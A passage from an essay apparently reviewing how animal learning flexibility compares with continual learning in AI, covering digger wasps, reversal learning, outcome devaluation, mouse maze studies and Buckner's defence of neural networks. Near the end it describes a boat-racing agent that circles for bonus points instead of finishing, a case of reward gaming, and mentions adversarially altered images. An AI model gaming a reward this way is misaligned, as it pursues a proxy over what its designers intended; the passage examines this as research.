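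Some researchers propose combining memory outside the weights with updates to the weights. *Position* (2026) proposes a modular memory that keeps new experience in the context at first, then in longer-term notes, and gradually moves it into the weights through infrequent updates. *ENGRAM* (2026) addresses when stored experience should enter training and when a system can delete the notes.

In existing results, putting information in the prompt seems to work better for facts, while changing the model's weights can work better for rules. O'Neill and colleagues' model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, against 46 per cent when it had learned the fact from varied examples and then learned other facts. The comparison is rough because the first figure was graded more leniently. Akyürek and colleagues gave a model ten solved examples of each of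 27 kinds of reasoning problem. It solved 50.5 per cent of new problems with the examples in its prompt, and 57.8 per cent after test-time training, which updated its weights using the same examples. However, the training made it worse on one kind of logic problem.

Notes might also fail where a skill is hard to put into words. A robot can write "pull the drawer harder", but it would struggle to describe how a slipping cup feels just before it falls. Recordings could preserve more than words can, but the robot would still have to use them quickly enough to keep the cup from falling.

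A decisive experiment would place three copies of one model in a workplace that its training did not cover and give them the same experience for months. One copy would keep its weights fixed and rely on context and notes, another would update its weights as it worked, and developers would retrain the third every few weeks. All three would have the same computing budget and face new problems of the same kind, as well as old ones to test for forgetting. If the copy with notes stopped improving while the one that updated its weights as it worked kept improving, weight updates would provide something that notes can't. If all three improved equally, there would be little reason to insist on continual weight updates.

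The researchers could also give the first copy's notes to a new copy. If the new copy immediately performed as well as the first, the notes would contain everything that mattered. Tablan and colleagues tried a small version of this test. Using notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 raised Mistral Large's success rate by 22 percentage points, so written notes alone passed on at least some of the lessons. The full experiment would have to run much longer than the four attempts per task in that test, because Dohare and colleagues' networks often improved over the first few tasks before they began to decline.

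## How flexible animals are, and what matching them would require

Researchers who want machines to keep learning after training often point to animals, which learn all their lives. Yet one of the most quoted animal stories in cognitive science is about a failure to learn. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to look around, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. In 1963, the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times in a row, and that the wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in.

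Wooldridge compared the behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer's memory. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too, but less obviously.

### What the wasps did

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as stubborn. In a second colony some distance away, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three repetitions, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. In a third place, the wasps fell for the trick every time. Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were the rule and the others were exceptions, but he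 didn't explain why.

Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. She pulled her prey straight in after about four repetitions on each of the first two days and after seven on the last. A popular biology book of 1931, which was probably Wooldridge's source, reported Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge retold only Fabre's result and left out his name, which made the story harder to check.

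The Peckhams' wasp changed her behaviour within each session but was no quicker to do so on the last day. In this she resembled a language model that adapts during a conversation and starts the next with no memory of it, although one wasp is very little evidence.

In a much larger test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 places each, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps went back inside all 15 times. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey straight in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Keijzer is therefore right that endless repetition isn't standard. Still, more than a third repeated themselves for as long as the test lasted, so the species isn't a good example of flexibility either.

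The repetition may also be less foolish than it looks. Brockmann thinks it almost certainly helps with prey that can get stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. In 1959, Walter Teschner noted that some related wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so a wasp that skips it has to find another way to turn. He also watched a wasp that had dug her burrow on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar in time. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it back with her legs while she turned. No experimenter had set up this problem, and her solution wasn't part of her usual routine.

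### Testing whether behaviour can change

Psychologists have more systematic tests of whether an animal can change its behaviour. In reversal learning, the animal first learns that one of two options, such as the left-hand lever, gives food. The experimenter then moves the food to the other option without any signal and counts the mistakes the animal makes before it switches. A rigid animal keeps choosing the old option, like the bandit player after its arms had swapped. When the experimenter keeps reversing the options, many species make fewer mistakes each time. The best possible score is one mistake per reversal, because the first mistake is the only sign that the food has moved.

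A detour task puts food behind a barrier, so the animal has to move away from the food to reach it. In a common version, the animal practises taking food from an opaque tube with open ends. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube and records whether the animal still goes to an open end or bumps into the plastic. This measures how well the animal can suppress the response of going straight for the food. But an animal that has never encountered clear plastic may also fail because it doesn't know the surface is solid.

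Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts with a result in mind. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, with the lever removed, the experimenter lets the rat eat some pellets and then makes it ill, so that it no longer wants them. A comparison group also gets pellets and illness, but at separate times. All the rats then get the lever back, but it no longer produces pellets, so they can't learn to press less from the bad taste of a new one. A rat that presses less than the comparison group from the start must have combined two pieces of knowledge, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

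Reinforcement learning offers two models of what the rat might be doing. In one, it stores a single value for pressing and adjusts it a little after each press:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

In the other, it has a world model and recalculates the value whenever it needs to decide:

value = P(pellet after pressing) × current value of a pellet

Suppose every press has produced a pellet worth 10 points, and the illness lowers a pellet's value to −5. The rat with the world model immediately values pressing at −5 and stops. The rat with the stored value still values pressing at 10, because it hasn't pressed the lever since the illness. If α is 0.1 and no more pellets come, its stored value falls to about 3.5 after ten presses. A rat that still likes pellets would show the same decline, so the experiment needs a comparison group.

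In 1982, Christopher Adams reported that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once the food it delivered had been devalued, but rats trained for much longer kept pressing. Psychologists took this as evidence that practice turns a deliberate action into a habit, which would correspond to a change from planning to relying on stored values.

Later experiments have made the effect look less reliable. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained on two actions for two different foods still responded to devaluation after long training. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits in people had failed. It is also hard to prove that a rat has formed a habit, because the evidence is that two groups behave alike, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

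Habits also have the advantage of speed, because looking up a stored value is faster than planning. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, recommend that engineers copy this arrangement, in which slow planning first produces a movement and a fast reflexive system eventually takes it over. If animals work this way, a rigid response to a sudden change doesn't prove that the animal can't plan.

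DQN agents trained on Atari games choose actions using stored values, which vary with what is on the screen. With their weights fixed, these agents can't even show the rat's slow decline in responding. A devaluation test for machines would be easy to build. An agent would learn to use two levers for two kinds of food, discover in a separate room that one food now loses it points, and then return to the levers. To pass, it would have to remember what happened in the separate room and connect that memory to the right lever.

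### How quickly mice learn

Animals can learn much faster than they do in standard laboratory tasks. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2024), the neuroscientist Mackenzie Mathis describes an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues in which mice that had freely explored a labyrinth needed only about ten tries to learn the way to a water spout. According to Mathis, this is 1,000 times faster than rodents learn the usual task, in which they choose between two alternatives.

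The same species can look like a fast learner or a very slow one, depending on the task. Mice live in burrows, so they are presumably well prepared to learn routes through tunnels, but nothing prepares them for an experimenter's arbitrary rule about which of two signals means "left". This makes it hard to claim that animals learn faster than machines by some fixed factor, since the factor could change a thousandfold with the task.

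Another experiment, by El-Gaby and colleagues, resembles meta-learning. Mice earned rewards by repeatedly visiting four places on a three-by-three grid in a fixed order. Each new task used different places but kept the same four-step loop. The mice improved much faster on the last five tasks than on the first five. They could also make correct inferences on the first trial of a new task. For example, a mouse that knows the loop can go straight from the fourth place back to the first, even though it has never made that trip. DeepMind's AdA agent had a similar ability but needed vastly more practice to acquire it.

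Mathis distinguishes learning a new skill from adapting one the animal already has. To study adaptation, her group trained seven mice to move a joystick. Each session had 75 normal movements, 100 in which a force pushed the paw off course, and 75 more without the force. The last 75 show how the mouse coped. If it had only stiffened its limb, its movements should return to normal as soon as the force disappears, but if it had learned to expect the force and push against it, its paw should at first veer the other way. A similar test would work for a walking robot that estimates how slippery the ground is from its recent steps.

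### Six abilities and their nearest artificial counterparts

These experiments suggest separate abilities that a machine would need to be as flexible as an animal. The table gives a possible test for each ability and the closest result among the artificial systems described so far.

| Ability | A measurable test | Nearest artificial result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few trials | Attempts needed to reach a reward reliably in a new maze | AdA improved within a few attempts at new simulated tasks |
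| Exploring | How much a period without reward speeds up later learning | GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games |
| Using known means for new goals | Outcome devaluation, or a new order of familiar goals | π0.7 put rubbish and dishes in the opposite places from those in its recordings when told to |
| Recovering from injury | Time until a damaged body can walk again | Cully and colleagues' robot found a new gait in under two minutes |
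| Learning for life | Speed on the thousandth new task, and memory of the first | Continual backpropagation preserved the ability to learn, but not old skills |
| Noticing when knowledge fails | Mistakes after an unannounced change | One run of GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets when its forecasts kept losing |

Some of these matches are loose. AdA's improvement doesn't show that it could learn a maze as quickly as a mouse. π0.7 received its new goal as an instruction, while a rat in a devaluation test has to work out that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Astra explored games in which exploration was the only way to score, whereas the mice explored the labyrinth before it held any reward.

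Each result also comes from a different system. A rat uses one brain to explore, learn, change its goals and limp on an injured leg, and nobody retrains it in between. A more demanding test would therefore put one artificial agent through all six, in random order, without letting its developers adjust it between tests.

The most important ability may be noticing that one's knowledge has failed, because an agent that doesn't notice has little reason to use its other abilities. Mathis cites a study in which researchers recorded an animal's brain activity as it learned which cues predicted a reward. When they reversed the rule, an area at the front of the brain produced signals that the researchers interpreted as a loss of confidence in the old rule. Bhatia's small puzzle model had no comparable signal, and its confidence was high even for wrong moves.

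Mathis proposes a system that would monitor its own errors. Specialised networks would each process one kind of input, such as images or body positions, and a language model would check how reliable they were. After a single error, the system would adjust its behaviour in context. If the errors continued, it would unlock and retrain the network responsible while the others kept working. She reports no experiments with this design. The hardest part is probably deciding which errors call for retraining, since a run of bad luck can look like a change in the world. The language model would also need to detect errors in situations its own training didn't cover.

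### Animal tests in a virtual arena

The Animal-AI project turns tests like these into a benchmark. An agent searches a simulated arena for food among walls, ramps and transparent barriers. Many of the tasks adapt experiments on animals, including detours and tests of whether the agent remembers food it can no longer see. The organisers of the first competition, the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, hid the test tasks, so entrants had to train their agents in arenas they designed themselves.

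In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues compared the competition's agents with children aged six to ten. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were clearly better at detours, at working out by elimination where food must be, and at keeping track of hidden food. Both did badly on tasks that required a tool. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues let language models control the agent through written commands. The models could complete some tasks without special training, but children still did better.

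All those agents and models are now obsolete. Given how quickly ARC-AGI-3 scores rose in 2026, the 2024 result is a poor guide to how current models would do in the arena. The comparison is also limited because the living competitors were children. They had years of experience with walls and windows, and many had presumably played video games. The study therefore shows that the agents lacked abilities that schoolchildren have, but it doesn't show how the agents compare with a rat or a crow.

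### What evolution supplies

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. He compares a child with a network trained on more than ten million labelled questions and answers. To get as many in a year, the child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night. Many researchers concluded that children must learn mostly from unlabelled experience. Zador replies that other animals have far less time to learn than children. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. No learning method could extract these skills from so little experience.

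He concludes that the animal's genes supply much of the skill. One of his examples is deer mice, whose burrows differ in length and complexity from species to species. A young mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still builds the kind of burrow its biological parents built.

But the genes can't list every connection in the brain. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so specifying which one a connection leads to takes about 26 bits. If each neuron had 1,000 connections, the full list would take about 1.8 trillion bits. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so the list would take more than 300 times as much space as the whole genome provides. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to contain compact rules for wiring the brain instead, and he suggests that such compression could also help artificial networks learn quickly.

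Inborn structure can make learning faster without determining what the animal learns. When young rats first explore an open space outside the nest, certain brain cells start to respond to particular places, forming a map of the space. The tendency to form a map is innate, but the map itself depends on the space. Evolution plays much the same role here as meta-training did for AdA.

If Zador is right, though, much of what looks like flexibility in animals is inborn preparation. The spider hunts well because its ancestors faced the same problem for millions of years, so hunting is like a situation that a machine's training already covered. Zador expects evolution to favour learning only where conditions change too fast for inborn behaviour to keep up. His argument explains why animals need so little practice at the kinds of problem their ancestors faced, but it gives no reason to expect them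 to cope with new kinds.

### Could a machine pass for a beaver?

Zador and colleagues (2022) draw on this history to propose an "embodied Turing test", named after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the simulated version, in which observers would watch the animal in a virtual environment. It also argues that the circuits animals evolved for controlling their bodies must already solve problems such as learning continually without forgetting.

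The test has the advantage of requiring many skills in one body, but it is a flawed test of flexibility because it rewards resemblance. An artificial digger wasp would have to re-enter its burrow repeatedly, about as often as Brockmann's wasps did, and one that solved the problem at once every time would fail. To measure flexibility, the examiners would have to disturb the animals, for example by breaking the dam or replacing the beaver's branches with plastic pipes, and compare how well they recover. Zador and colleagues allow for separate tests of generalisation and continual learning, so their programme could include such disturbances.

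They also expect that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching animals' perception and movement, and that human-level intelligence would then be a considerably smaller step. Zador wrote in 2019 that AI couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning and that nobody could build a machine capable of loading a dishwasher. Language models have since solved Olympiad mathematics problems, and Physical Intelligence's robots have put dishes in the sinks of unfamiliar homes, with mixed success. AI evidently didn't need to match animals' perception and movement before acquiring abstract skills. The prediction that perception and movement would be hard to match has held up better, since household robots still struggle with drawer handles that any visitor could use.

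In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Bing Brunton considers it a reasonable hypothesis that AI may need a body, because the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent, people and some animals, have one. This is weak evidence by itself, since those systems also share other traits, such as breathing. She argues more specifically that a body can reduce how much the brain has to control. A springy leg, for instance, absorbs some of the shock of uneven ground. Brunton and her collaborators are building a model of the fruit fly that combines its nervous system with its body. If the simulated fly coped with disturbances better than the same controller did in a simpler body, that would be direct evidence for her view.

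Andrej Karpathy doubts that animals are the right model for today's systems. In October 2025 he told Patel that developers are building "ghosts", because they train models to imitate what people have written on the internet. He regards pre-training on text as a crude substitute for evolution, which gives a newborn zebra most of what it needs to run. He was responding in part to Richard Sutton, who wants machines to learn from their own experience, as animals do.

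Karpathy's comparison suggests that a model's strengths and weaknesses should depend on what people have written down. This is consistent with models doing extremely well at mathematics but less well at handling objects, since text describes little of what the hand feels. It is less consistent with Astra's success in games that nobody had described. Reinforcement learning may explain that success, and the word "ghost" becomes less apt as developers rely on it more.

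### Whether critics ask too much of networks

All these comparisons depend on knowing how well people and animals perform. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Cameron Buckner argues that critics of neural networks often overrate people, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. He sees it in several common criticisms, including that networks need too much data and that tiny changes to their inputs can fool them.

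Buckner observes that people undercount the data humans get from experience. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees at least 6,000 views of it, rather than one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and recombines them into new ones. Buckner estimates that the ten minutes could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

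We can check this argument against his own comparison of Go players. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on more than 160,000 human games and then played over 100 million against itself. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life. To make up the difference, he would have had to replay each one 2,000 times in his head. If we count a person's mental replays, we should also count each time a program reuses a stored position in training.

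Successive glimpses of a toy are almost as repetitive as pictures from one camera trap, so the infant's ten minutes contain far fewer than 6,000 useful examples by Chollet's measure, which doesn't count repeated information. Buckner's recount therefore narrows the gap for recognising objects but leaves a very large one in Go.

Buckner has a better case when people appear to learn from one example. Adults can copy an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once, but they have had years of practice with other characters. Some programs match this ability only because their designers wrote the relevant knowledge into them. Buckner cites Zador for the view that the genome probably has room for only general wiring principles, so people must have learned the specific knowledge from experience. Zador uses the same limit to explain how inborn structure speeds up learning. These two claims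 are compatible, but until someone measures how much of a skill comes from experience and how much from inborn structure, we can't say exactly how much practice a person needed for it.

Buckner's discussion of brittleness includes pictures that researchers have altered to fool a network. One network recognised a panda, but after a change too small for people to see, it labelled the picture a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence. Buckner questions whether such answers are always foolish. Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that networks had labelled as objects, and people could often pick the network's label from a list. The networks had no way to answer "none of these". Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered pictures, and the networks still did well on ordinary ones, which suggests that they were using real regularities that people can't see.

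That defence works when the dispute is about the right label for an odd picture. It doesn't apply to the Atari agents that failed when the boxer turned red, because nobody disputes their scores. A real regularity can also cause trouble, as the metal tokens in the hospitals' X-ray scans did. Buckner doesn't claim to answer this kind of criticism, since he expressly sets aside whether networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks.

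People can be brittle too, like the players who faced disguised objects in Dubey and colleagues' game or a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. But a person or a rat can usually improve with further attempts, while a fixed policy without memory makes the same mistake each time the test is repeated. A fair comparison should therefore record how badly each does on the first attempt and, as reversal learning experiments do, how many attempts each needs to recover.

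Buckner also defends networks that collect rewards in ways their designers didn't intend. One agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to pick up bonus points and never finished the race. He compares it with people who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues in the video game Fallout 4 because each one earned a little experience. Both behaviours look equally pointless from outside, and the game's designers are arguably to blame in both cases. But if an update removed the reward for statues and the players read about it, most would presumably stop before building another. The boat agent, with fixed weights and no memory, would keep circling after the bonuses had lost their value.
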